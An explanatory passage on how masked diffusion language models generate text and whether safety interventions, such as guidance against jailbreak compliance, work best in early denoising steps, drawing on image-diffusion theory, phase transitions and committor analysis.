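# Early denoising steps in diffusion text generation and the timing of safety interventions

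## How diffusion models write text, and the claim about early steps

A diffusion language model generates text by starting from noise and turning it into words over a series of steps. Most other language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the most common kind of diffusion language model, the noise is a row of mask symbols, and the model replaces a few of them with tokens at each step until none remain.

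Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but users find prompts that get around this training. One remedy is to change the model's predictions while it generates a response. With a diffusion model, the developer must choose at which denoising steps to do this. Several safety papers from 2025 and 2026 recommend the earliest steps, arguing that these determine what the response will be about, including whether it complies with a harmful request, and that later steps determine only the wording. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what happens within a step.

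### Masking and unmasking

Training starts by damaging ordinary text with a fixed procedure. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) defines this "forward process" with a single rule. At noise level t, each token stays unchanged with probability αₜ and otherwise becomes a mask symbol. The probability αₜ falls from about 1 for clean text to about 0 at the highest noise level, where almost every token is masked. The rule applies to each position independently, and a masked token stays masked as the noise rises.

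A neural network then learns to predict the missing tokens from the visible ones. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in the survey *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, point out that this is nearly the training task of BERT, an older model built for reading text. The difference is that a diffusion model's masking rate varies at random between none of the text and all of it, so the network trains on every stage from fully masked to complete text. The training objective averages the prediction error over all these rates, dividing each error by the masking rate so that heavily masked examples do not count for more just because they have more tokens to predict.

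Generation runs the other way. Suppose a user asks how to keep cut basil fresh, and the model has eight positions to fill in four steps, two per step. (The example is invented, and it treats each word as one token.)

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ |
| After step 1 | Keep | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | water |
| After step 2 | Keep | □ | stems | □ | □ | glass | □ | water |
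| After step 3 | Keep | □ | stems | in | □ | glass | of | water |
| After step 4 | Keep | the | stems | in | a | glass | of | water |

At step 1 the network reads the prompt and the eight masks and gives a probability for each token in its vocabulary at every position at once. The sampler, the procedure that turns these probabilities into text, draws a candidate for each position. This produces a complete draft, though probably a poor one. The sampler keeps two candidates, "Keep" and "water", and masks the other six positions again.

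At step 2 the network processes the whole text again, now with two words in place. "Leaves" and "stems" may have been about equally likely in position 3 before, but with "water" at the end of the sentence, "stems" becomes more likely. Steps 3 and 4 repeat this with more context each time. An answer that told the user to put the basil in the fridge was still possible when step 1 began, but had become unlikely by the end of that step.

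Committing a token means fixing it at its position so that the standard sampler does not change it again. In the example, the sampler commits two tokens per step and copies them forward through the rest of the run. This permanence comes from using masks as the noise, and the mathematics of diffusion does not require it. As Kuleshov and colleagues explain, the forward process never turns a mask back into a token, so training never includes an example of a wrong word that needs revising.

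Parallel prediction can produce words that don't fit together, because the model draws each candidate in a step independently of the others. In the survey's example, "she sell", each word would have been fine next to a different partner. This happens more often when the sampler commits more tokens per step.

### Which predictions the sampler keeps

In the basil example, the sampler had to choose two candidates out of eight. Models differ in how they make that choice, and the simplest rule is to choose at random. When the noise level drops from t to a lower level s, each masked position is unmasked with probability (αₛ − αₜ)/(1 − αₜ), and the network predicts its token. If αₜ falls linearly as t rises and there are four steps, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. With eight positions, the sampler adds two tokens per step on average, although in a single run it may add three at one step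 and one at the next.

Most current models use confidence instead. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version, in which the sampler ranks the candidates by the probability the network gave them, commits the top k, and returns the rest to the mask. Researchers call this low-confidence remasking because it masks the low-confidence candidates again. "Remasking" can also mean masking a token the sampler had already committed, which plain masked diffusion does not do but some later methods do. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, confidence rules greatly improve text quality, and every open-source diffusion model uses one.

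A confidence rule commits the tokens the network predicts with the highest confidence, whether or not they carry the meaning of the response. The token with the highest confidence may be "Sorry" at the start of a response, or the full stop at the end. If early steps do fix the substance of a response, that must be because of which tokens these networks happen to predict with high confidence.

### Blocks, and the contrast with left-to-right models

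Plain masked diffusion requires the response length to be fixed in advance. The usual solution is to generate text in blocks. The model fills one block of positions by diffusion, freezes it, and moves on to the next block to the right, continuing until it produces an end marker. Blocks also save computation, because the model can store and reuse its internal results for finished text.

A block sampler therefore falls between the two families. An autoregressive model calls its network once per token, and each token depends only on the tokens to its left. Within a block, a diffusion model can commit the last word before the first, each prediction uses context from both sides, and the number of network calls depends on the number of steps, not the length of the text. Normally, neither kind of model can revise a token after committing it. But the first tokens a diffusion model commits can be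 anywhere in the block, while an autoregressive model always starts with the opening words.

Block length also changes what "early" means. According to the survey, LLaDA, the open model used in most of the safety work, generates in blocks of 32 tokens. A 128-token response would then take four blocks, and if each block gets the same number of steps, the last would still be fully masked three quarters of the way through the run. Its first step would be early for the block but late for the response. Yusuf and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their tests with adversarial prompts by setting both block and response length to 128 tokens. Their sampler takes 64 steps and commits two tokens per step on average, so the first quarter of a run, 16 steps, already produces about 32 tokens.

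### The models in the experiments and the models in use

Three masked diffusion language models appear often in this literature. MDLM (2024) is a small research model that continues a given text and was not trained as an assistant. Yusuf and colleagues used a version trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and had it write 1,024 tokens in 1,000 steps. LLaDA (2025) has 8 billion parameters and was trained from scratch as a diffusion model. It comes in a base version and an "Instruct" version that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Researchers also use a refined release, LLaDA-1.5. Dream (2025) has 7 billion parameters and also comes in an Instruct version.

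Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) note in *The Tokens Strike Back* that the samplers of LLaDA and Dream differ from MDLM's only in how they choose which masked positions to reveal. MDLM picks them at random, while LLaDA and Dream pick them by confidence, so a result that holds for all three is unlikely to be caused by one selection rule.

By late 2026 diffusion language models were in commercial use. Inception, which sells access to a series called Mercury, reported in *Introducing Mercury 2.5* that dozens of enterprises had put Mercury 2 into production, for search, voice and coding products among others. Mercury 3 came out in October 2026. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, it is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury, writes over 1,000 tokens per second, and outperforms GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's fast models, on a range of benchmarks.

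Google previewed a model called Gemini Diffusion in May 2025 but, according to Willison's *DiffusionGemma* (2026), announced nothing more about it for a year. In June 2026, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag introduced an open 26-billion-parameter successor, which anyone may download and modify, in *DiffusionGemma* (2026). NVIDIA's open Nemotron Diffusion models have between 3 and 35 billion parameters, and the LLaDA family now reaches 100 billion.

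DiffusionGemma uses random tokens from the vocabulary as noise instead of masks, so a response starts as 256 positions of gibberish. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the sampler accepts the predictions with the least uncertainty at each step and replaces all the others with new random tokens. It stops once the predictions have low uncertainty and no longer change, which takes about 12 steps on average. An accepted token can still change at the next step, but not after its block is finished.

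Some models use noisy embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent tokens, instead of discrete noise. In *Towards Training Your Language Flow Model from Scratch*, Rombach (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind and found it competitive with open discrete diffusion models in mathematics, code and following instructions.

The argument about early steps depends on committed tokens being permanent, so it applies only partly to these newer designs. In DiffusionGemma, an error at an early step need not constrain later steps in the same block, but an error in one block does constrain the next. The commercial models are even harder to judge. Customers use Mercury as an online service, through Inception's own platform or other companies such as OpenRouter, but methods that change a model's predictions during sampling need access to its internals. This is one reason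 the evidence comes mostly from LLaDA and Dream, which are small by the standards of late 2026.

### Two ways of counting steps

Papers on this subject number the steps in opposite directions. Yusuf and colleagues count by noise level, so with 64 steps, step 64 is the fully masked start and step 0 is the finished text. Li and colleagues count up from the fully masked sequence at 0 to the finished response at the highest number. "Step 60 of 64" is therefore near the start of generation in Yusuf and colleagues' numbering and near the end in Li and colleagues'.

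The public code for LLaDA also counts upwards, starting at 0, and Yusuf and colleagues had to convert some of their own settings to report them consistently. They write the range of steps when an intervention is active with the larger number first. Their window [64, 46] covers a little less than the first third of the run, but a reader used to counting upwards would place it near the end. Below, an early step means one near the start of generation, when most of the response is masked, whatever number a paper gives it.

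### The claim and its three parts

Yusuf and colleagues state the claim while discussing their Safety-Aware Denoiser, a method that pushes a model's predictions away from a collection of unsafe texts. They tried the method over different ranges of steps and got the best results when most of the intervention fell in roughly the first quarter. They take this to support a common intuition about diffusion, that "early steps set the coarse semantic trajectory" (for instance, whether a continuation commits to a hazardous intent) and later steps mainly refine the form. They credit the same observation to Li and colleagues, who call it denoising-path dependence, meaning that a token fixed at an early step becomes permanent context for every later step and so constrains the rest of the generation.

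It is easy to read this as a single claim, but it contains at least three, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that *the outcome is settled early* if nobody intervenes in the run. A researcher can test this by stopping a run after a given step, letting the sampler finish the partial text many times with fresh random draws, and counting the refusals. The share of refusals estimates the committor, the probability that a partial text ends in a response with a given property if decoding continues under a stated rule. The outcome is settled when this probability is close to 0 or 1. The claim must specify the sampling rule, because a sampler that can revise committed tokens may reach a different outcome from a partial text whose outcome is settled under the standard sampler.

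An outcome can also be settled before the first denoising step. If a request is so plainly harmful that a model refuses it in nearly every run, the committor for refusal is close to 1 while the response is still all masks. In that case, the prompt settled the outcome rather than the early steps.

Another claim is that *intervention works best early*. A fair test applies the same intervention, at the same strength and for the same number of steps, at different points in the run. Masked models give a mechanical reason to expect early interventions to do better, because guidance of this kind acts on the predictions for masked positions, and fewer positions remain masked as the run proceeds. In a run of 64 steps over 128 tokens, an intervention in the first quarter starts with 128 masked positions, and one in the last quarter starts with about 32. The early intervention can do more even if nothing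 about the outcome has been settled yet. An advantage for early intervention is therefore weak evidence that outcomes are settled early, although writers on the subject often make that inference.

The boldest part of the claim is that *early intervention suffices*, meaning that a developer can switch the intervention off after the first stretch of steps and lose little. It also has the most practical value, since every guided step takes computation and can damage the text. Testing it requires comparing early guidance with guidance that stays on throughout, rather than with late guidance. This part could be false even if the other two are true. For example, a response might open with an apology, settle into what looks like a refusal, and supply the harmful material further down, or a later block might contain harmful text after a harmless first one.

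The experiments that inspired the claim provide more evidence about some of these parts than others. Yusuf and colleagues varied when their guidance was active, and Li and colleagues forced a word such as "Sorry" into the response at different steps. Both experiments show what happens when someone intervenes, but they provide much less evidence about when an undisturbed run becomes predictable.

### Attack success rate and the judges behind it

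Almost every experiment in this field reports an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts whose response is rated harmful by a second model, the judge. Lower is safer. Li and colleagues use a general language model as the judge. Yusuf and colleagues use two specialised classifiers, Llama-Guard-3-8B for continuations of toxic text and the HarmBench classifier for jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). ASRs are comparable only when they come from the same judge and the same set of prompts.

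Judges may flag a harmless response because it mentions a dangerous subject or repeats the request while declining it, and they may pass a harmful one whose style is unusual. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 40% of the responses are harmful, the measured ASR is 39%, because the two kinds of error almost cancel. If only 5% are harmful, the measured ASR is a little over 9%, and about half of the apparent successes are false alarms. Low ASRs are therefore less reliable than high ones, and with this judge the measured ASR would still be 5% if a defence removed every harmful response.

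An intervention can change the style of the text as well as its content, and this can change the judge's error rates. The ranking of two methods may then be wrong, whereas constant error rates would preserve it. Yusuf and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic judges of safety and refusal may be sensitive to output style. An intervention can also lower ASR by making the model incoherent, since garbled text is harmless. Careful papers therefore also report a measure of text quality, such as perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, or BERTScore, which compares answers to harmless prompts with reference answers.

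Small differences may also be due to chance, so a one-point drop in the unsafe rate is very little evidence that a defence works. Yusuf and colleagues measured the unsafe rate of unmodified LLaDA twice, with different prompts and a different random seed, and got 19.8% and 20.8%. For MDLM they got 38.4% and 37.8%.

Refusals must be counted separately because a response can be harmless without being a refusal. Yusuf and colleagues count them mainly by searching for set phrases. Their list includes obvious ones, such as "I cannot assist", but it also includes "not able to" anywhere in a response and "Hello!" at the beginning. The search therefore counts a helpful answer that opens with "Hello!" as a refusal, and it misses refusals that use none of the listed phrases.

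## Coarse-to-fine generation in images, and why masked text differs

The idea that early steps settle the substance and later steps the detail comes from image diffusion, where it has a physical explanation and considerable experimental support. The explanation depends on Gaussian noise, which image models use and which adds a random number to every pixel. Masks hide text differently, so language needs a separate argument.

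### Why Gaussian noise hides detail first

An image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and carry its layout and large shapes, while high-frequency waves carry edges and texture. In natural images the low frequencies are far stronger, and power (the square of a wave's strength) falls roughly as a power law as the frequency rises. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* that Gaussian noise, by contrast, has about the same strength at every frequency.

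Image diffusion mixes image and noise in changing proportions:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a falls from 1 for a clean image to almost 0 for pure noise. If a wave has power S in the clean image and the noise has power 1 at every frequency, the wave's signal-to-noise ratio is aS/(1 − a). The ratios below assume, for illustration, that S is 10,000 divided by the square of the frequency.

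| a | Frequency 1 (layout) | Frequency 10 (parts) | Frequency 100 (texture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 990,000 | 9,900 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

When the ratio is well below 1, the noise hides the wave. Adding noise moves down the table, so texture disappears first and layout last. Generation starts in the bottom row, where the network can barely detect the layout and has to guess everything finer, and moves up. By the time texture becomes recoverable, the layout is 10,000 times stronger than the noise and was settled long before.

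Yi and colleagues explain the order slightly differently, attributing the loss of signal mainly to the factor √a, which shrinks the image as noise increases. This factor cannot fully explain the order, because it shrinks every frequency equally. The rest of the explanation is in how the noise and the image are distributed. Yi and colleagues class the lowest fifth of the spectrum as low-frequency, and they measured that the other four fifths contain most of the noise but little of the image.

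Dieleman's essay *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (2024) compares this process to a language model writing from left to right, because an image model produces the low frequencies first and then uses them to produce the higher ones. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025) examines whether this order is essential, or whether a model could generate all frequencies at the same rate, or even the fine detail first. The arithmetic above doesn't require the usual order, which comes from the particular pairing of data and noise. If a developer used noise whose power fell with frequency exactly as the image's does, the three columns of the table would be identical and layout would not emerge before fine detail.

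### What image models settle early

Yi and colleagues looked for this coarse-to-fine order in Stable Diffusion 1.5, then a standard open text-to-image model. They generated images from 2,600 prompts in 50 steps each and recorded the model's cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each region of the image draws on each word of the prompt. In one example, the maps already had the outline of the finished object after 10 steps. Across all prompts, the outlines in the maps quickly approached those in the final images.

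They also tested how long the model needs the prompt by supplying it from the start and removing it partway through. The table shows how well the finished images match their prompts, averaged over 30,000 captions and scored by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. DDIM and DPM-Solver are two common samplers.

| Model and sampler | No prompt | First 20% of steps | First 40% of steps | All steps |
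|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDIM | 16.7 | 28.2 | 30.5 | 31.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, DDIM | 16.7 | 29.7 | 31.1 | 31.4 |
| PixArt-Alpha, DDIM | 14.6 | 15.0 | 19.6 | 28.2 |
| PixArt-Alpha, DPM-Solver | 14.9 | 20.6 | 29.4 | 30.7 |

For the two Stable Diffusion models, the first fifth of the run provides 80% or more of the benefit of the prompt. Yi and colleagues conclude that the prompt has most of its effect early, and they use this to cut generation time by about a quarter. For PixArt-Alpha with the same sampler, the first fifth provides almost none of the benefit, and the first 40% provides little more than a third. With DPM-Solver, the first 40% provides nearly all of it. So even among image models, how much of the early run matters depends on the model and the sampler, and a fraction measured on one system can't be relied on for another.

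In *Diffusion in Diffusion*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran a text-to-image model for 1,000 steps, gave it the prompt for only 100 consecutive steps, and changed only the timing of those steps between runs. The finished image matched the prompt best when those steps came near the start. Once the main content had formed, the prompt had almost no effect.

The same paper also has evidence that guidance can come too early. Its method places a picture, such as a face, into a new scene by repeatedly adding and removing noise over a chosen range of steps. The steps count down from 1,000, which is pure noise. Ten volunteers rated the results from 0 to 5. The range from 700 to 500 scored 4.6, while the earlier range from 900 to 700 scored 1.5 and the later range from 500 to 300 scored 0.8. Wang and colleagues explain that the surrounding noise overwhelms a picture inserted too soon. They also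 found that a large face settles earlier than a small one, as the frequency argument predicts.

*Semantics Lead the Way* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that image models form high-level content slightly earlier than texture. It splits the image's internal representation into a semantic part and a texture part, and widens the lead by giving the semantic part a noise schedule that runs ahead. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the model trained up to 100 times faster than an earlier baseline without guidance, and its best version reached state-of-the-art image quality. Part of the gain is probably due to the semantic features, which come from a pretrained vision model. But the staggered schedule also improved existing methods that already used such features and denoised everything together, so the order itself seems to help.

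Lettering is an exception to the rule that late steps matter little. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *How Control Information Influences Multilingual Text Image Generation and Editing?*, studied models that draw signs, posters and book covers. They guided the model with a picture of the required characters and switched this guidance off at different stages. When it was off in the early steps, the lettering did not suit the scene and the background could change completely. The model often drew the wrong characters when the guidance was off in the late steps. They therefore trained one control network for the first half of the run and another for the second.

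The frequency argument still holds for lettering, since strokes are fine detail and form late. But the assumption that fine detail carries little meaning fails, because a slightly wrong stroke can make a different character, while a slightly wrong patch of fur still looks like fur. Small details also matter in written language, where a single "not" or quantity can change the instructions in a response.

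### How a sample's class becomes fixed

According to the frequency argument, denoising gradually recovers finer and finer waves. A related theory, based on the physics of phase transitions, predicts that some properties of a sample become fixed quite suddenly.

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, start with a dataset of only two numbers, −1 and +1. The noisy value is θ times the original number plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 − θ², and θ rises from 0 to 1 during generation. At first, denoising pulls every value towards the midpoint, 0. The midpoint becomes unstable when θ⁴ + 2θ² = 1, at θ ≈ 0.64, and denoising then pulls each value towards −1 or +1. Random fluctuations around this moment determine which number a value moves towards. Much earlier fluctuations hardly matter because the pull towards 0 erases them, and much later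 ones are too weak to move a value to the other side.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a noisy value will end at +1 (its committor). For a value equal to θ, which is where +1 would be without noise, this probability is 52% when θ is 0.2, 80% at the critical point and 99.98% when θ is 0.9. The transition therefore falls in the middle of the decision, and the outcome is settled somewhat later.

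Raya and Ambrogioni tested the theory on trained image models by starting them late, giving them pure noise at a step where they would normally receive a partly formed image. On all five datasets, image quality stayed about the same up to a certain starting point and then deteriorated sharply. An image model can therefore skip its earliest steps with little loss of quality. This complicates the advice to intervene as early as possible, since guidance during those steps may have no lasting effect.

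Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, extend the analysis to data with many dimensions. They stop a run partway, make two copies, finish each with independent noise, and record how often both end in the same class. With two equally common classes, agreement rises from 50% at the start of generation to 100% at the end. They call the transition "speciation" and predict its timing with the equation

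Λe^(−2t) = 1

where t is time measured from the clean image, so a large t is near the start of generation. Λ is the variance of the data along its main direction of variation, which in their model is the one that separates the classes. Noising shrinks this variance by the factor e^(−2t), while the noise itself has a variance of about 1. The class therefore emerges when its own signal-to-noise ratio reaches 1, just as a wave does in the table above.

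The class emerges early because many pixels carry evidence about it. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If Λ is also 3,072, speciation occurs at t ≈ 4, when the image has less than 2% of its original strength. A single pixel would be unreadable at that point, but 3,072 weak pieces of evidence add up. The changeover takes about one unit of time whatever the size of the image, so it takes up a smaller share of the whole run as images grow. Experiments on several collections of real images supported the predictions.

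In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) looked for the transition in photographs. They added noise to ImageNet pictures for part of a 1,000-step process and then had a model denoise them. With a little noise, only details changed. When they added noise for about half the steps, the class of the picture changed abruptly, for example from a dog to a jaguar. Low-level features changed gradually as the noise increased, and some remained after the class changed, so the jaguar had the dog's paws and ears.

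This last finding does not follow from the frequency argument, which implies that small features should vanish before the class does. Sclocchi and colleagues explain it with a hierarchical model in which a class produces parts, parts produce smaller parts, and so on down to the visible data. Each item can take several equivalent forms at the level below. The denoiser can recover a small feature from nearby data alone, but to recover the class it must work up through every level, and uncertainty can accumulate along the way. In a deep hierarchy, the chance of recovering the class drops suddenly to that of a random guess at a certain noise level.

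In the review *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023), Ambrogioni acknowledges that such transitions are hard to prove for complex data but thinks the image experiments together strongly suggest them. On ImageNet, the class remained undecided for roughly the first half of the steps, and none of these findings places the decision at the very start of a run.

### Transitions in hierarchical text

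Language is also hierarchical, since documents contain sentences and sentences contain phrases. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to masked text, beginning with an artificial grammar. A class symbol at the top produces two symbols, each of those produces two more, and after nine rounds there are 512 visible tokens. Each level has 32 possible symbols, and each symbol has eight interchangeable expansions. Because the rules are known exactly, an algorithm can calculate the best possible guess about the class from any partly masked text, without training a network.

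The transition came when about 30% of the tokens were masked, and the class could be identified from the visible tokens only below that level. A sampler working in random order therefore has to fill in about 70% of the text before the class is fixed, so the most general property of text in this grammar is one of the last to be settled. The figure applies to one choice of settings, and real language has far more redundancy than these random rules. The result is still a clear counterexample to the idea that masked diffusion must settle general properties before specific ones.

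The researchers then tested MDLM on ordinary English. They took 300 passages of 128 tokens from WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, masked part of each one, and had the model fill the gaps 50 times at each masking level. Isolated words changed when there were few masks, but as masking increased, neighbouring words began to change together, as they would if the model had replaced one phrase with another. These linked changes extended furthest, over seven or eight tokens, when about 60% of the text was masked, and became shorter at higher masking levels.

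Sclocchi and colleagues interpret the peak as a phase transition like the one in their grammar. To check whether correlations between neighbouring items could produce it on their own, they analysed a random field with a power-law spectrum but no hierarchy. In that field, the range of linked changes kept growing up to the highest noise level, without peaking earlier. The peak in English is therefore reasonable evidence of hierarchical structure. It is much weaker evidence of when a response's topic or intention becomes fixed, because seven or eight tokens is only the length of a phrase and the experiment did not measure the class of a passage. It also involved no user request, which would narrow the possibilities before the first step.

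The theory carries over more directly to other kinds of discrete noise. Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026) analyse binary data in which noise flips each value at random in *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models*. They derive a condition for speciation of the same form as Biroli and colleagues' equation, and confirm it in simulations and in a model trained on black-and-white images of handwritten digits. A random flip is more like the random tokens in DiffusionGemma than like a mask, because it leaves a wrong value in place and the denoiser must treat each visible value as uncertain evidence. Masking removes all evidence from the hidden tokens but leaves the visible ones reliable.

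### What carries over to masked text

In an earlier essay, *Diffusion language models* (2023), Dieleman questioned what "high frequency" could mean in language. In the frequency argument, a given level of noise leaves strong waves readable and weak ones unreadable. A mask hides a token completely, and the masking rule treats every position alike, regardless of the token's importance. When 90% of a recipe is masked, the name of the dish is as likely to be hidden as any comma.

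*Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Gupta, Satwik and colleagues, 2026) deliberately adds a coarse-to-fine order to text generation. The method labels positions in the training text by importance, so that a heading can rank above body text, and gives each rank its own masking schedule. For example, at a noise level t between 0 and 1, headings might stay visible with probability 1 − t² and body text with probability 1 − t. At t = 0.7, that leaves 51% of the heading tokens and 30% of the body tokens visible. At each generation step, the model first predicts the rank of each masked position, and higher ranks are more likely to be filled in early.

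This reduced perplexity on WikiHow how-to articles by up to 7 points compared with MDLM. On Sudoku puzzles, where the ranks put the easiest cells first, it raised the share solved correctly by up to 8.6 percentage points over earlier diffusion models. The design is similar to that of Pan and colleagues, who also used separate noise schedules to generate the important content earlier. However, Pan and colleagues strengthened an ordering that image models already had, while Gupta and colleagues had to introduce one.

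Without such labels, a coarse-to-fine order in text can have only two sources. One is the order in which the sampler commits tokens, which is random in MDLM and based on the model's confidence in LLaDA and Dream.

The other is dependence between tokens. Some properties of a response affect many of its words, so a few words are enough to identify them. Suppose a response is equally likely to be a refusal or an answer, and each visible token doubles the odds of the correct one. After ten tokens, the odds are about 1,000 to 1. In a 128-token response, this happens 8% of the way through, whichever ten tokens come first. If the order is random, a detail that depends on one token, such as a dose, has only an 8% chance of being visible by then. General properties would emerge first in this example because the evidence for them is spread across many tokens. In the artificial grammar, the evidence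 about the class lay in combinations of many tokens, and the class emerged late. The image results cannot show whether refusal in real models is more like the first case or the second, so this has to be tested in those models.

Masking also changes how sharp a transition can be. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models*, compare masks, random replacement and Gaussian noise on an artificial task where the model must reproduce one string from a large random collection of binary strings. If there are about 2²⁸⁹ strings of 1,000 positions each, every revealed position halves the number that still fit. About 500 strings remain after 280 positions, and almost certainly only one after 300. The window in which the string is decided therefore covers a few dozen positions at most. Chen and Wang prove that, apart from logarithmic factors,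 this window's share of the noise range shrinks in proportion to 1/d for masks, where d is the string's length, but only to 1/√d for the other two kinds of noise. For a length of 1,000, ignoring constants, the shares are 0.1% and about 3%.

Random strings are very different from language, and the task is to identify a whole string, not a broad property such as refusal. But the example shows how a sharp transition can mislead. The string becomes identifiable between positions 280 and 300, yet the first position revealed ruled out half of the remaining candidates, just as the 289th did. The outcome becomes predictable late in the run, although the choices that produced it were spread evenly over the preceding steps.

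In Raya and Ambrogioni's model, by contrast, the process erases early fluctuations, and an image model can do without its first steps. A standard masked sampler erases nothing, so masked text lacks the physical reason for working from coarse to fine. Its early steps can still matter because, unlike an image model, the sampler cannot undo them.

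## How the first committed tokens constrain the rest

Once a masked diffusion model commits a token, that token remains in the context for the rest of the run. How much the early tokens determine a given property of the final text depends on how closely they are tied to that property.

### An example with two outcomes

Suppose a model refuses a certain request 40% of the time and otherwise answers it. Every token is typical of either refusals or answers, and refusal-type tokens make up 80% of the tokens in a refusal and 20% in an answer. The sampler commits one token at a time, and the tokens are independent of each other given the outcome.

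Suppose a response has a 40% chance of being a refusal, and each token is of the refusing type with probability 0.8 in a refusal and 0.2 in an answer. The first token is then of the refusing type with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%. If it is, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a refusal from 40% to 0.32/0.44 = 73%. If it is of the answering type, the probability falls to 0.08/0.56 = 14%. The chance that the next token is of the refusing type rises from 44% to 64% after a refusing token and falls to 29% after an answering one. The sampler draws the first token partly by chance, and that draw makes the rest of the response more likely to agree with it, even though no step chooses the outcome in advance.

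To measure how much a token settles, count a refusal as 1 and an answer as 0. The variance of the outcome starts at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and averages 0.156 after one token, so the first token removes about 35% of it. Repeating the calculation for more tokens gives:

| Tokens committed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance removed | 0% | 35% | 52% | 66% | 81% | 95% |

Every token provides the same kind of evidence. Early tokens matter more here only because they come first, when there is more variance left to remove, and each later token removes less than the one before.

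The first tokens constrain the rest in left-to-right models too. Such a model with the same probabilities would produce the same table, because its first words become context for everything after them.

Early tokens are permanent once committed, but they can settle an outcome early only if they are informative about it. Suppose a property depends only on the last token the sampler reveals (whether one particular word is "not", for example) and the other tokens carry no information about it. In a 128-token response, if the probability of the property starts at 40%, it stays there for the first 127 tokens and then jumps to 0% or 100%. The early tokens remove none of the variance.

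### The committor as a running probability

Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) develop a general theory of this process in *Commitment Before Realization*. They study responses that must satisfy a constraint, such as containing certain keywords. They track the committor, which here is the probability that a partial text will end up satisfying the constraint if the sampler continues without guidance. In the refusal example, the committor starts at 40% and moves to 73% or 14% after the first token.

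They prove that without guidance the committor is a martingale, meaning its expected value after the next step equals its current value. This follows from the law of total probability. In the example, the committor rises to 73% in 44% of runs and falls to 14% in the other 56%, so the average is still 40%. A single run can drift towards success or failure, but the average over many runs cannot rise unless something changes the predictions.

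The martingale property also determines the average total variance removed over a run, which is q(1 − q) if the committor starts at q. This total can be divided among the steps in any way. In the example, it is 0.24, of which the first token accounts for 0.084 and the second for 0.042. When everything depends on the last token, the final step accounts for the whole 0.24.

Zhou and colleagues make the same point with a toy process in which the outcome has a fixed chance of being decided at each step. If that chance is 20%, 89% of runs are decided within ten steps, but if it is 2%, only 18% are. The committor is a martingale in both cases, so that property alone gives no reason to expect outcomes to settle early.

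### What one guided step can do

The theory says more about guidance. Zhou and colleagues use classifier-free guidance, a standard method in which the network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference:

guided score = score with prompt + w × δ

Here δ is the score with the prompt minus the score without it, and w is the strength of the guidance. Exponentiating the scores turns them into probabilities, so guidance multiplies each candidate's probability by e^(wδ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. It can make an unlikely candidate likely, but a candidate with zero probability under the unguided model stays at zero.

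Let q′ be the committor after the next step. For small w, one guided step raises the expected chance of success by

gain ≈ w × Cov(δ, q′)

where the covariance is taken over the next states that the unguided sampler could reach. In words, guidance helps when it favours tokens that lead to better prospects.

In the refusal example, suppose δ is 1 for refusing tokens and 0 for answering ones. The covariance at the first step is 0.44 × 0.56 × (0.73 − 0.14) = 0.144. With w = 0.5, the formula predicts a gain of 7.2 percentage points, and the exact gain is 7.3. With w = 2, the strength used in most of the experiments below, it predicts 29 points and the exact gain is 24, so the formula is only a rough guide there. After five refusing tokens in a row, the committor is 99.9% and the covariance has fallen to 0.0009. The same intervention then has almost no effect, because nearly every continuation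 is a refusal anyway.

Guidance can also fail while the outcome is still open. If δ is the same for every candidate, rescaling cancels it. If guidance favours candidates with worse prospects, the gain is negative.

The formula explains little of what guidance does in a real model. Zhou and colleagues searched individual runs for steps with a positive covariance. They found none on most of the prompts that depended on guidance (97% of prompts in a length task, 82% for sentiment and 52% for keywords). When they guided keyword runs only at the steps they had found, they recovered about 18% of the benefit of full guidance. They conclude that the benefit is spread too thinly over the run for their measurements to detect, and they do not identify its source.

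### The commitment horizon

To decide when guidance can stop, Zhou and colleagues compare finishing the same partial text with guidance on until the end and with guidance off from that point. The gain from one step is not enough to decide this, because a later step may gain more. The value of the remaining guidance is the chance of success with guidance on minus the chance with it off. At any guidance strength, this value exactly equals the sum of the expected gains from all the remaining steps.

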